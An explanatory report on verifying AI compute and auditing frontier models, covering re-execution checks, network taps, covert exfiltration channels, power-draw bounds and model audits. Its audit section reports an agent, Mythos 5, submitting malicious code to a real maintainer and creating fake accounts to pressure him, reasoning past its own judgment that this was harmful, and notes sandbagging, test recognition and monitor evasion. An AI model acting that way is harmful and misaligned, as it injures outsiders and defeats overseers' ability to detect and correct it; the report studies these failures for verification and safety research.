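Some mismatches are unavoidable because computers round numbers. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and adds 1.00, 0.004 and 0.004. If it works from left to right, each small number is rounded away and the total is 1.00. If it adds the two small numbers first, the total is 1.01. Neural networks perform a huge number of such additions, and their order depends on the type of chip, the software and how many other requests the server is handling.

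A tiny difference between runs can change which of two almost equally likely words a model chooses, and the rest of the text may then diverge. *DiFR* (Karvonen, Reuter and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment in which a model answered the same prompt 1,000 times, always choosing the most likely next word, and produced 80 different answers.

One remedy is software that always adds numbers in the same order. This can make repeated runs identical on the same kind of chip, so the verifier can require an exact match. DiFR is designed for the many data centres that use a mixture of chips and software, and it measures how far an output departs from what a trusted copy of the model would have produced.

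A language model gives each possible next token a score. In the most common method of choosing among them, the server adds random noise to every score and picks the token with the highest total:

total = score + T × noise,

where T, the "temperature", sets how much chance affects the choice. The noise comes from a seed, so a verifier who has the seed can recreate it exactly. DiFR takes the highest total that the verifier finds and subtracts the verifier's total for the token that the provider reported. If the totals are 7.31 and 7.30, the gap is small enough to be a rounding difference. A gap of 3 suggests that something else happened. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares the result with those from honest machines. Feeding the finished text through the model all at once is often three to five times faster than generating it.

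Karvonen and colleagues tested the method on three open models with 8 to 30 billion weights, collecting about a million tokens from each of nine set-ups per model. Some set-ups ran the model as declared but differed in their chips (A100s or H200s), software and way of dividing the work. The others had deliberate faults, such as weights stored at much lower precision, a wrong seed or a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0.

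More than 98% of tokens matched exactly between provider and verifier. DiFR distinguished the low-precision model from the honest one almost perfectly within 300 tokens, while subtler changes typically took 1,000 to 5,000 tokens to detect. When the researchers adjusted the temperature of a faulty model to fool a simpler statistical test, that test did little better than chance, but DiFR still detected the faulty model.

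For the largest model, the standard score could no longer reliably detect the small change in temperature when the verifier had to accept honest work from several kinds of chip. It worked again when the verifier used the same chips and software as the provider, and combining the gaps differently also helped.

A second version of DiFR compares compressed snapshots of the model's internal values and can detect the low-precision model from two tokens. It needs 25–75% less data than existing methods such as *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025). But snapshots cannot prove that the model wrote the text, because a provider could invent a text, run it through the right model and report genuine snapshots.

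These tests mostly concern a company that serves a cheaper or faulty model, and a state would try harder to deceive. The tests also allow too many false alarms for a treaty. Karvonen and colleagues measured detection with up to 1% of honest batches wrongly flagged, and at that rate 3,200 checks would produce about 32 false alarms. A verifier would need a stricter threshold and probably more tokens per check.

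### A tap that neither side has to trust

The hashes are useful only if the prover trusts the verifier's tap not to leak secrets and the verifier trusts the prover not to falsify the hashes. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* proposes a gateway on every link between a data centre and the outside world. The gateway uses passive optical splitters, which divide the light in a fibre without processing it. Each side receives its own copy of what the other's devices send, so the prover can recalculate every hash and confirm that the verifier receives nothing else.

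The gateway also has to stop the prover from hiding messages in the traffic. Every packet has fields that the sender can fill in freely, such as port numbers, and a sender could use them to encode a message. The gateway overwrites these fields with random numbers and releases packets on a fixed schedule. Both sides contribute to each random number and commit to their contributions before revealing them, so neither can control the result.

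Storage would be affordable. According to the paper, storing one hash per token for 100,000 chips that each produce 2,000 tokens a second would take 200 petabytes a year. The prover would also have to keep 1,260 petabytes of original data, on hard drives costing about €22.5 million, which is less than 1% of the cost of such a data centre. Hashing tokens in groups would greatly reduce the volume.

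Grouping tokens also protects the prover's secrets. If each hash covered one token and no unpredictable data, the verifier could hash all 200,000 or so tokens in the model's vocabulary and see which one matched. In a month, an attacker with a single specialised chip could work through plausible sequences of up to about seven tokens. The paper therefore suggests putting at least ten tokens in each message.

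Some hidden channels would remain. The largest is the model's own output, because a verifier who tolerates rounding differences also lets the prover choose between nearly tied words. The paper puts this freedom at about 0.1 bits per token. A fully occupied cluster of 200,000 chips could then smuggle out

200,000 × 2,000 × 0.1 = 40 million bits per second,

enough to copy a one-terabyte model in under three days. This is a worst case in which the prover controls every output, but it means that rounding differences are a security problem as well as a nuisance. Exactly repeatable software could bring the figure close to zero.

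The prover could also fake hardware failures and encode a message in the point at which each answer breaks off. At normal failure rates, this would carry only about 1,000 bits a day, far too few to send out a model, but seven bits are enough to report which of a hundred secret experiments worked. The gateway limits only what leaves the site, so verifiers who want to enforce a ban on research would also need taps between the chips or other evidence of how the chips spend their time.

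The gateway exists only as a design, some calculations and a simulation written in Python. The simulation handled about 39 million bits per second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 billion. Commercial taps already work at such speeds, and the German stock exchange uses dozens of them to monitor trades. But the complete gateway is only at about readiness level 3. The paper estimates that a demonstration device would cost roughly as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months.

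### Repeating a training run

Proof-of-learning applies the same idea to training. The prover saves a copy of the partly trained model, called a checkpoint, at regular intervals, and keeps the data and settings for each interval. The verifier picks an interval, repeats the training steps from the checkpoint at its start, and compares the result with the checkpoint at its end.

The time and storage needed for the check depend on how often the prover saves a checkpoint. If 16,000 H100s train a model with 400 billion weights for 65 days and the prover saves a checkpoint every hour, a trusted cluster of 1,000 H100s would need 16 hours to repeat one interval and about ten months to repeat 459. With a checkpoint every minute, repeating 459 intervals would take only five days. But each checkpoint takes up about 5 terabytes, because it includes running averages that the training software keeps for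 every weight. Storing all the one-minute checkpoints would take about 470 petabytes, or roughly €8 million of hard drives at the price used for the gateway.

Checking inference takes much less computation. A sample of 3,200 segments of 5,000 tokens each contains 16 million tokens, which the cluster of 100,000 chips in the gateway example produces in less than a tenth of a second. At the same average speed per chip, one chip would take a little over two hours to rerun the sample, and less if the verifier feeds in whole texts at once.

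Training also magnifies rounding differences, because each step starts from the previous step's result. A trusted cluster with fewer chips divides the work differently, so it adds numbers in a different order. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* proposes a way for a third-party auditor to check training despite such differences.

Researchers disagree about how practical this would be for every training run. In the comments on Cankaya's draft, a critic argued that exact repetition requires every software library, compiler and data pipeline to behave predictably at once, and that any update could break it. The critic expected the burden to slow honest work and drive it to unmonitored machines. Cankaya replied that inference software usually gives identical results under fixed conditions, which the critic accepted for inference but not for training. Cankaya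 suggests starting with inference and auditing finished models until methods for checking training are ready.

That order affects which agreements are possible. *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification* (Lui, 2026) notes that checks on inference could support a coordinated pause on training. Checks on training are arguably harder, but they would let some training continue within agreed limits.

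### Proving that memory is empty

A secret training run has to store its model between steps, so a verifier could disrupt it by regularly erasing the machines' memory. To check that the erasure worked, the verifier fills the memory with random data and then asks for randomly chosen parts back. A chip with 80 gigabytes of memory that secretly reserved one gigabyte would be missing 1/80 of the random data. About 370 requests would give the verifier a 99% chance of detecting this.

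The chip must not be able to fetch the missing data from another machine. The verifier also has to erase or remove the server's ordinary memory and disks, which can hold much more than the chip.

*Can governments quickly and cheaply slow AI training?* suggests erasing memory every few minutes. In reinforcement learning, a developer has to keep copying the updated model to the machines that attempt the tasks, and frequent wipes would destroy each update before the copying finished. This is one of three measures that, according to the post, would each probably make training with current algorithms infeasible. The others are accounting for more than 95% of a site's computing and reducing the hidden channel in model outputs to below 0.01% of its capacity. The 0.1 bits per token in the gateway paper are about 0.5% of the theoretical maximum, so if both percentages measure the same thing, the channel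 has to shrink another fiftyfold. According to the post, no known prototype reached any of the three thresholds.

### Two pilots

*AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development*, by the hardware engineering firm Amodo, describes two projects that are testing these ideas on real hardware. In the first, Amodo is building a re-execution system that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200 chips. The DiFR tests used H200s without a tap, so this pilot could show whether the taps record enough traffic to repeat the work, and how much the equipment slows the servers. In the second, Amodo is working on memory wipes, power analysis and the design of the taps.

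The start-up Lucid Computing runs a testbed for verification methods inside a research cluster, with monitoring equipment on racks of H100 servers. A government-funded red team has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the results, including negative ones.

The post gives no results from either pilot. Both firms would also benefit if governments and AI companies spent more on verification. Lucid's arrangement reduces this conflict of interest because the company does not control the test plan.

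### Trusted clusters, scale and deceptive code

No one has yet built a trusted cluster that satisfies two rival states, and Baker and colleagues list this among the main open tasks. The verifier would prefer computers made in its own country, but different chips round numbers differently, which makes the comparison less conclusive. The gateway paper suggests that the verifier could use the same chips as the prover without trusting them, and control everything that enters or leaves the cluster, or it could write software that imitates the arithmetic of the prover's chips exactly. Researchers have done this for individual parts of a chip, but not for a whole model.

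Cryptographic proofs could eventually make the trusted cluster unnecessary, and Cankaya would switch to them once they are practical. In February, *Privacy-Preserving Mechanisms Enable Cheap Verifiable Inference of LLMs* (2026) described the best zero-knowledge checks of language models as thousands of times slower than ordinary inference. In November, Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) introduced a newer system, FlashProve. With such proofs, a provider could commit to a particular model and then show that each answer came from it.

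Going from one rack to 100,000 chips would partly mean buying more of the same equipment. Physical security is harder, because an unmonitored cable or a hidden radio transmitter would bypass every tap. Training spread over several data centres adds long links that are difficult to guard and carry too much traffic to record in full. Cankaya suggests sampling the fibres in these links at random, so that the prover never knows which one the verifier is watching.

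The tools are not ready to deploy, according to *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting data centres down and relying on inspectors and satellites. Working verification tools would allow the data centres to reopen.

Even a perfect re-run would show only that the declared code and data produce the declared result. A developer could secretly train a model and then declare its weights as the random starting point of a new run, and every later interval would still repeat correctly. The developer and the verifier can prevent this by jointly choosing the random seed that generates the starting weights.

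Deceptive data are harder to detect. A developer could use a hidden model to write training text for a declared one, passing on some of the hidden model's abilities. The declared run would again repeat perfectly, and the text might look ordinary. According to Baker and colleagues, testing for code and data designed to fool partial re-execution is an unsolved problem.

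## How much hidden computing can power measurements rule out?

A power meter is an obvious way to look for work that re-execution can't reveal, because chips draw electricity whenever they compute and the prover doesn't control the meter. Technicians can clamp one onto a cable in an existing data centre and seal it against tampering. An antenna, microphone or thermal camera beside the rack would also be outside the prover's control.

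But a regulator who wants to rely on a sensor has to know how much computing it could miss. A meter may measure electricity to within 0.1%, and the regulator may still not know how much computing that electricity powered. *Can Power Draw Constrain Covert Compute?* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) uses measurements of Nvidia's A100, an older AI chip than the H100, to calculate how large this uncertainty is.

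### Why energy is not a count of operations

A chip's power draw is roughly

power = energy per operation × operations per second + overhead,

where the overhead is whatever the chip draws for purposes other than computing. The meter shows only the total. If every operation cost the same energy, the verifier could subtract the overhead and divide. In fact the cost depends on the number format, the values the chip multiplies, where it stores them, and the supply voltage. The prover controls all of these, and the meter shows none of them.

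Kimpson and colleagues measured the energy used by matrix multiplication, the main operation in neural networks, under 60 combinations of number format, values and storage. It ranged from 0.79 to 19.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule) per operation, so one kilowatt-hour could power between 1.8 × 10^17 and 4.6 × 10^18 operations. The number format accounts for most of that range, but even with the format fixed, the energy per operation varies by a factor of two. Voltage would probably widen the range by another half, but the researchers could not measure this because their cluster did not let them set the clock speed. The overhead also varied, with an idle chip drawing between 63 and 96 watts depending on its state.

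### Two limits on hidden work

In the study's model, the prover declares a number of operations in a particular format, and another method, such as re-execution, has confirmed that this work ran. The verifier also has a meter it trusts. Energy and machine time then both limit how much undeclared work the prover can do.

The verifier will raise an alarm if the meter shows more electricity than the declared work could have used, so the energy used by any hidden work has to fit within the uncertainty about how much the declared work used. Hidden work also has to fit into the machine time that the declared work leaves free.

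Beta is the largest amount of hidden work that satisfies both limits, divided by the work the machine could do in the declared format if it ran at full speed throughout. For an A100 with declared work in a 16-bit format, the two limits are

energy limit = 2.14 × h + 0.26

time limit = 2 × (1 − h),

where h is the share of full capacity that the declared work takes up. The 2.14 is the uncertainty in the cost of a declared operation (2.19 − 1.10 picojoules) divided by the lowest cost of a hidden one (0.51 picojoules). The 0.26 comes from the uncertain overhead. The time limit contains a factor of two because the A100 can process another number format twice as fast, which a worst case has to allow for.

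| Capacity used by declared work | Energy limit | Time limit | Beta |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.47 | 1.8 | 0.47 |
| 42% | 1.16 | 1.16 | 1.16 |
| 90% | 2.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| 100% | 2.4 | 0 | 0 |

In the worst case, beta is 1.16, so the meter cannot rule out hidden work larger than the chip's entire declared capacity. An H100 that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second in ordinary training uses about 40% of its peak speed. If the A100 figures applied to it, the verifier's uncertainty would be close to its maximum even when the developer was honest. A regulator could not fix this by requiring 90% utilisation, because training doesn't come near the published peak.

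The bound is deliberately pessimistic because it sets every unknown to the value that would most help a cheater, and perhaps no real program could reach all of those values at once. The researchers also ran pairs of jobs that used equal energy, with undeclared work added to one job in each pair. The largest addition was 0.41 of capacity. The true worst case for this chip is therefore between 0.41 and 1.16, and even 0.41 would make a meter alone a poor basis for a compute threshold.

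A real installation might do worse. The experiment used the chip's own energy counter, which was reasonable in a laboratory, but a verifier can't trust that counter. An external meter would also measure the power used for cooling and lost in power conversion, which adds to the uncertain overhead.

### What more information buys

Beta falls as the verifier learns or assumes more. Each row in the table below adds to the knowledge and assumptions in the row above. The last column applies the figures to 100,000 chips that can each perform 10^15 operations per second, or together about 2.6 × 10^26 operations in 30 days.

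| What the verifier knows or assumes | Beta | Operations not excluded in 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| The meter reading and the declared number format | 1.16 | 3.0 × 10^26 |
| The energy cost of the declared work, from re-running it at the same clock speed | 0.34 | 8.8 × 10^25 |
| Hidden work costs at least as much per operation as a layer of a real language model | 0.071 | 1.8 × 10^25 |
| The chip was in use throughout, so its overhead was that of a working chip | 0.059 | 1.5 × 10^25 |

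Re-running the declared work on a trusted cluster shows how much energy it should have used. This helps only if the verifier knows the original chips' clock speed, because voltage changes with clock speed. Otherwise beta stays at about 1. According to Kimpson and colleagues, no method of measuring clock speed is ready for use. An antenna beside the rack might eventually measure it, since a circuit emits radiation at the frequency at which it switches.

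The trusted cluster also needs similar chips. Energy use per operation differed by no more than 2–3% between A100s, and the beta of 0.34 is based on a slightly larger gap of 0.05 picojoules. With a gap of 0.2 picojoules, which the study uses to represent chips from different makers, beta rises to about 0.54. A rival state that insisted on using domestic chips would therefore get a weaker bound.

The fall from 0.34 to 0.071 depends on an assumption about undeclared work, which the verifier can't check. The lowest-energy operations the researchers measured compute nothing useful, so the researchers also measured one layer of Pythia-6.9B, a small language model, in two configurations. Its operations used at least 2.53 picojoules each, about five times as much. The researchers don't claim that every useful computation uses that much energy, so 0.059 describes a favourable case and a regulator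 should not treat it as a guarantee.

About 70% of the remaining 0.059 comes from the overhead. If the verifier could measure the overhead directly with a trusted on-site device, beta would fall to 0.030.

### From a share to a threshold

Even at the lowest figure in the table, the meters could not rule out about 1.5 × 10^25 hidden operations at the site over 30 days. The hidden total could pass 10^25, the threshold at which the EU presumes systemic risk, after about 20 days. These amounts show the limits of the measurements and are not estimates of how much computing anyone is hiding.

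Beta is a share of the site's capacity, whereas legal thresholds are fixed totals, so the amount of hidden computing that the meters can't rule out grows for as long as the site operates. Over a year it would reach 1.9 × 10^26 operations. It would stay below 10^25 for a whole year only if the site had no more than about 5,400 of these chips.

The A100 figures may not apply to other chips. Newer chips have different number formats and voltages, and nobody has published the same measurements for them. The study also gives no version of beta for a whole facility, where the prover decides how to divide the declared work among thousands of chips. The numbers for a large modern site could be better or worse.

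How long a verifier can rule out a hidden run depends as much on the threshold as on the sensor. The European Commission can change the 10^25 figure through a delegated act (European Commission, *Article 51*). Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, reported in April that experts and EU governments had urged an update, and that tens of models would probably pass the threshold within months. The Commission had not committed to an update. If it chose 10^26, a verifier with a beta of 0.34 could rule out a hidden run of that size for about the first 34 days, and one with a beta of 0.059 for more than six months.

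### Checking the kind of work

To enforce a rule that allows inference at a site but bans training, a verifier needs to know what kind of work ran, not how many operations it took. The pattern of the GPUs' supply current over time is more useful for identifying the work than the total. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson tested whether a monitor could recognise undeclared work when given only examples of declared work.

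The test used a single H200, the successor to the H100, with a current probe clamped around its supply cable. The probe took about 200,000 readings a second and recorded 23.4 hours of activity. The declared work was reading prompts, generating text and sitting idle. Kimpson fitted a statistical model to recordings of this work (the "reference") and set it to flag any five-second stretch that looked unlike the reference. An alarm started when the model flagged three of five consecutive stretches.

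The method flagged at least 99.9% of the stretches that contained training, including training that Kimpson disguised in five ways. On a separate test day, it caught all 188 hidden episodes, which lasted from five seconds to four minutes, and its median detection delay was three seconds. It raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work.

The false-alarm figure is weak evidence of how the monitor would perform on busy chips, because the chip was idle for all but about half an hour of those 8.8 hours. The monitor raised no alarm while the chip was generating text, but so short a test is consistent with a rate of up to six false alarms an hour. Even one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours would mean about 11,000 an hour at a site with 100,000 monitored chips. The verifier would need a way to combine readings from many chips, which the study did not test.

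The reference recording is the other weak point. When Kimpson left idle time out of it, the monitor was in alarm for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, so a verifier would notice the mistake at once. Other mistakes were harder to notice. With one inconsistent reference, the monitor missed all 188 episodes and raised no alarms on declared work. Training that runs while the reference is being recorded could have a similar effect. Kimpson therefore recommends that the verifier witness the recording and regularly test the monitor with known training that resembles the declared work as closely as possible. The recording should also cover several days, because a monitor whose reference came from about four minutes of one run flagged 29% of the same kind of work on other days.

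An alarm means only that some computing was undeclared. The monitor reacted as strongly to ordinary non-AI computing as to training, so inspectors would have to investigate before accusing anyone.

A classifier, by contrast, learns from labelled examples of training. Two published versions of the classifier in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* did poorly on Kimpson's recordings. One labelled all declared prompt reading as training, and the other missed one of the hidden runs entirely. The two studies used different sampling rates and filters, which may explain part of the failure, but a verifier's equipment would also differ from the equipment used to develop the classifier.

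Kimpson's approach avoids that problem by recording the reference on the monitored chip. But the test used a 168-million-weight model on one chip, whereas frontier training uses thousands of chips together. The disguises were also fixed in advance, so the results don't show how the monitor would perform against someone who studied it and adapted. A commercial service that runs many models would have much more declared work to record.

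Fast probes also raise a confidentiality problem. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* cites attacks that used physical emissions to recover a neural network's design and weights, so a prover might insist that the raw recordings stay on site.

### Meters alongside other evidence

A slower meter on the whole facility probably reveals less and is easier to install than a probe on every chip. A regulator could use it to look for the rhythm of training, in which chips alternate between computing and exchanging results about once a second. Kimpson and colleagues simulated such a meter and found that it needs at least two readings a second, each averaged over no more than half a second. At one reading a second, the detection rate fell from nearly 100% to 33%. The smart meters on most American commercial buildings record every 15 minutes or hour, according to Parshall,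 so a regulator could not use their existing records for this.

Finding the rhythm is enough for a ban on all training, but it doesn't reveal how large the training run is. An agreement that permits small runs needs an estimate of their size, so the verifier has to go back to total energy, with the uncertainty that beta describes.

Meters may be better at finding undeclared machines than at counting operations on declared ones. Parshall suggests comparing meter readings inside a declared site with measurements from the grid. The electricity entering the site should equal what the listed equipment uses plus known losses, and a persistent gap would point to unlisted equipment. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used this kind of comparison across about 9,000 devices to find cannabis growers stealing power. By Parshall's estimate, each grower drew only 20 to 40 kilowatts, and the utility cut annual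 theft by more than 80%. At a 100-megawatt data centre, though, a metering error of 0.1% is 100 kilowatts, enough to power about 60 H100s and their cooling.

No one has yet tested this inside a data centre, but the potential gap is far smaller than the one beta allows on declared chips. A verifier could use meters to look for unlisted machines and undeclared kinds of work, and re-execution to check the declared work. Meters will be much more useful for a numerical cap on computing once someone can observe the clock speed independently.

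## What must be solved before an auditor can vouch for a model?

Meters and re-execution show what the chips do, but enforcing a rule that a model must be safe, or must pass a test before release, requires someone to examine the model itself. This is subgoal 1B in Baker and colleagues' scheme. As of late 2026, an auditor can show that a model is dangerous far more easily than that it is safe.

### Ability, tendency and safeguards

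A regulator might want an auditor to certify what a model can do, how it tends to behave, or whether the developer's safeguards work, and each of these claims needs its own evidence.

| Claim | Evidence for it | How the evidence can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| The model cannot do something harmful | Skilled testers fail to make it do so, with good tools, enough time and no filters | The testers missed a method that works |
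| The model does not tend to do it | Behaviour in many realistic tasks, and records of real use | The model recognised the test or had no opportunity |
| The safeguards prevent it | A red team fails to get past them, and records show that they were running | The developer left some traffic unprotected |

An auditor also needs a way to find where a model's safeguards are not running, a problem that has already occurred. Anthropic uses classifiers, programs that screen a model's conversations, to block help with biological weapons. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, the classifiers did not run on the company's human-feedback platforms from May 2025 to April 2026. About 50,000 people had access and generated around 133 million exchanges. A red team attacking the public product would have found the classifiers working, so an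 auditor would have needed records of which traffic they covered to find the gap.

### An attack during a test

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests what frontier models can do under deliberately permissive conditions. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity challenge in July 2026 in which AI agents had open internet access and some safety filters were switched off. In 10 of 122 runs, an agent took unsanctioned action against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did so in nine of its 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the worst case, the model submitted malicious code to a stranger's software project and created fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept the code. AISI (2026) reports that no real-world harm followed.

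Mythos 5 had described the maintainer as a simulated "persona". *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026), AISI's inquiry published in October, examined whether that mistake explained the attack. Agents on long tasks periodically replace their history with a summary. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and added up to 16 pieces of information indicating that the maintainer was a real outsider. They either let the model continue in a simulation or asked it about the attack.

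With about four additions, Mythos 5 usually said, when asked, that the attack was out of scope and would harm a real person. But even with all 16 additions, it still attacked in every run. Adding a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK" as well reduced this to three of 25 runs. Six of the seven models tested frequently attacked in situations where they called the attack harmful when asked.

The researchers think Mythos 5 engaged in "motivated reasoning", because its invalid arguments always supported carrying on. For example, it took a file of instructions for AI coding assistants as a sign that the maintainer was an AI agent, although a human who uses such assistants would have the same file. Such arguments can also defeat a safeguard. Järviniemi and colleagues report that Anthropic's offline monitor would probably have missed Mythos 5's conduct in a similar incident at Anthropic, because the model's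 reasoning appeared to justify it.

The team then ran eight models through 100 simulated challenges and counted how often each tried to deliver malicious code to an outsider.

| Model | Runs with an attempted delivery | Main stated reason for holding back |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 (Anthropic) | 60% | Practical obstacles |
| GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) | 32% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 4.8 (Anthropic) | 8% | Practical obstacles |
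| GPT-5.6 Sol (OpenAI) | 7% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 1% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Mythos 5.1 (Anthropic) | 0.3% | Out of scope or harmful |
| Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 0% | Out of scope or harmful |
| GPT-5.5 (OpenAI) | 0% | Practical obstacles |

### What a score measures

Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5 both scored zero, but an auditor should interpret the two scores differently. GPT-5.5 mostly held back because it met or expected obstacles, so it might attack where attacking is easier. A test of a model's tendency to attack therefore has to vary the obstacles, or it will partly measure ability. Interviewing the model would be an even worse test, since Mythos 5 gave good answers about attacks it later made.

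A developer can also train a model to do well on the test itself. Alignment benchmarks are meant to show whether a model acts as its developer intends. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies report results on these benchmarks, but that it is hard to tell whether training simply taught the models to game them.

Evidence from people can be just as weak. In February 2026, Anthropic relied partly on a staff survey to argue that there was very little risk of its model Opus 4.6, or a weaker one, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, found that the survey provided little evidence because it had a small sample, coarse questions and poor framing. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion, based on its own tests and the lack of any public report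 of such automation.

### Abilities that a test fails to bring out

A single success proves that a model can do something, but repeated failures don't prove that it can't, because the testers may have written poor prompts, supplied the wrong tools or stopped too early. In AISI's simulated challenges, for example, Opus 4.8 often reached the limit on how much text it could handle, and longer runs might have produced more attacks.

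Outside evaluators seldom have time to test everything themselves. METR (2026) had ten business days of access to Mythos 5.1, with the model's reasoning visible, to check its ability to do AI research. METR ran a few tests but relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with an employee. An evaluator in that position can notice inconsistencies but depends on the developer to have run the benchmarks well.

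A model may also perform badly on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that the company's models might have stronger hidden abilities than it believes. Testers can counter sandbagging by fine-tuning the model, which means training it briefly on the task so that it shows more of what it can do. To do this, they need access to the weights or a developer willing to run the training for them.

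However hard testers try, someone may discover a better method next year. A careful auditor would therefore state the effort on the certificate, for example that ten specialists who were allowed to fine-tune the model tried for four weeks and failed. The certificate would expire when better tools appeared.

### Models that recognise tests

In AISI's 100 challenges, GPT-6 Astra correctly stated in 89% of runs that its tool results were fabricated. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 24% and the other models in fewer than 10%. A model may look worse than it is if it attacks only because it treats the target as fake. Järviniemi and colleagues still recommend counting such attacks as important evidence, because Mythos 5 attacked a real person while calling that person simulated.

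A model may behave better than usual if it suspects that its alignment is being tested. Mythos 5 raised the possibility of a test in only 2% of runs. Anthropic's newer models raised it much more often and attacked much less, so the researchers could not tell whether those models were safer or just better at recognising the test.

Auditors can look for such suspicions in a model's written reasoning, but may not find them all. When the researchers asked Mythos 5 afterwards what the test was for, it named alignment in 45% of cases. The question itself may have prompted some of those answers, but the gap between 2% and 45% suggests that a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. AISI is working on more realistic simulations, which would help, but each generation of models may also get better at spotting them.

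### Failures too rare to see

Suppose a model fails in a share p of trials. The chance that n independent trials are all clean is (1 − p)^n. The largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of this solves

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n.

After 3,000 trials without a failure, an auditor can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 1 in 1,000. If users give the model a million similar tasks a day, it could still fail nearly 1,000 times a day within that limit. To show with the same confidence that the rate is below 1 in a million, the auditor would need three million trials without a failure. If each were a long agent task costing $10, the test would cost $30 million. In other fields, probabilistic risk assessment reduces the need for such tests by combining the known failure rates of parts, but nobody has comparable figures for the parts of a neural network.

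The trials also have to be independent. Thirty runs of one scenario give an auditor less information than one run each of thirty different scenarios. If a model had run once through each of AISI's 100 challenges without an attack, the upper bound on its attack rate would still have been about 3%.

Test awareness weakens the bound further. If a model recognises a share a of the trials and never fails in those, the bound becomes

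p < 3 / (n × (1 − a)).

If a model completes 3,000 trials without a failure but recognises 90% of them as tests, only the other 300 show how it behaves when it doesn't recognise a test. The auditor can therefore claim only that its failure rate in that situation is below 1 in 100. If the model recognises every trial as a test, the auditor can't put any bound on that rate.

Any such figure holds only for conditions like those in the test. Mythos 5 took unsanctioned action in 21% of its runs on AISI's original challenge, but attempted to deliver malicious code in 60% of the simulated runs. The rate can also be far lower. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a scan of about 141,000 transcripts of cyber tests in which Claude models might have reached the internet. The scan found three cases of unauthorised access to other organisations' systems,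 or about one in 47,000 transcripts. At that rate, a test of 3,000 trials would have a 6% chance of including at least one case.

Searching records can therefore reveal failures that no practical test would produce. But the first scan missed some transcripts, and Anthropic found a fourth incident while assembling material for METR. Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts, and Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that a first stage had flagged for signs of internet access. The search found the four known incidents again and no others as severe.

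Finding all four incidents is reassuring, but four is too few to estimate precisely how much a search misses. A search that detected only half of such incidents would still find all four about 6% of the time. With 95% confidence, the result rules out only detection rates below about 47%. An auditor could get a better estimate by planting a few hundred realistic incidents in the records and counting how many the search finds.

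### What the auditor gets to see

Many of these problems are worse for an auditor who can only type questions into a model.

| Access | What it allows | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Queries to the public product | Showing that a harmful ability or behaviour exists | What the model could do without its filters |
| Queries with filters off and reasoning visible | Better tests of ability, and some signs of test awareness | Whether the written reasoning is complete |
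| Internal documents | Checking the developer's argument and test methods | Whatever the documents omit |
| Weights and internal activity | Fine-tuning, and looking for signs of deception inside the model | How a behaviour arose |
| Training records, logs and staff | Tracing a behaviour to its cause, and checking that safeguards ran | Whatever people or records conceal |

AISI had full access to the written reasoning of every model in its inquiry, and its researchers say they could not have understood the incident without it. But they lacked information about Mythos 5's training. They suspect that it rewarded finishing tasks too strongly, but could gather only indirect evidence.

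The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), founded by OpenAI's former policy chief Miles Brundage, wants audits to carry a grade for thoroughness. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes four AI Assurance Levels. AAL-1 is a time-limited audit, which Fortune (2026) compares to the outside tests that AI companies already allow. AAL-4 is continuous checking designed to work even if the developer tries to deceive the auditor. *Toward Consistent Auditing of AI* describes assurance as rising from limited to very high as the auditor gets more access. AVERI treats AAL-1 as the baseline and AAL-2 as the near-term goal.

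A domestic regulator with legal powers could start at the lower assurance levels, whereas a treaty between rivals would need something like AAL-4. The level describes the audit rather than the model, so an auditor with complete access could still reach the wrong verdict at a high assurance level if the model recognised the test.

### Access without leaks

Developers have reasons to limit auditors' access. Weights are valuable to thieves, test transcripts can contain instructions for an attack, and training methods would help competitors. An auditor who collects such material also becomes a target. METR (2026) disclosed that in March attackers stole one of its keys for using public models, and in May attackers probed its systems. METR believes they obtained no sensitive information and treated both incidents as near-misses.

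A secure facility avoids copying secrets to the auditor's own computers. It could work like this:

1. The developer loads the model onto computers in a locked room with no outside connection, and records its hash.
2. The auditors bring in their tests and run them there. They may inspect weights and transcripts but cannot take them away.
3. A reviewer whom both sides accept checks everything that leaves against an agreed list, such as scores, error rates and short excerpts.
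4. The facility keeps a sealed record so that another auditor can repeat the test. The auditors also compare the hash with that of the model in service, to confirm that users get the same one.

Limiting how much data can leave an audit protects the weights well. If each audit may release one megabyte, copying a one-terabyte model would take a million audits. The limit does not protect a training method, which an auditor could remember and describe in a sentence. To protect methods, developers have to rely on contracts, screening and perhaps a ban on auditors moving straight to a competitor. The trusted execution environments described earlier could replace parts of the locked room once they work reliably on large clusters, but they would not stop auditors from disclosing what they have read.

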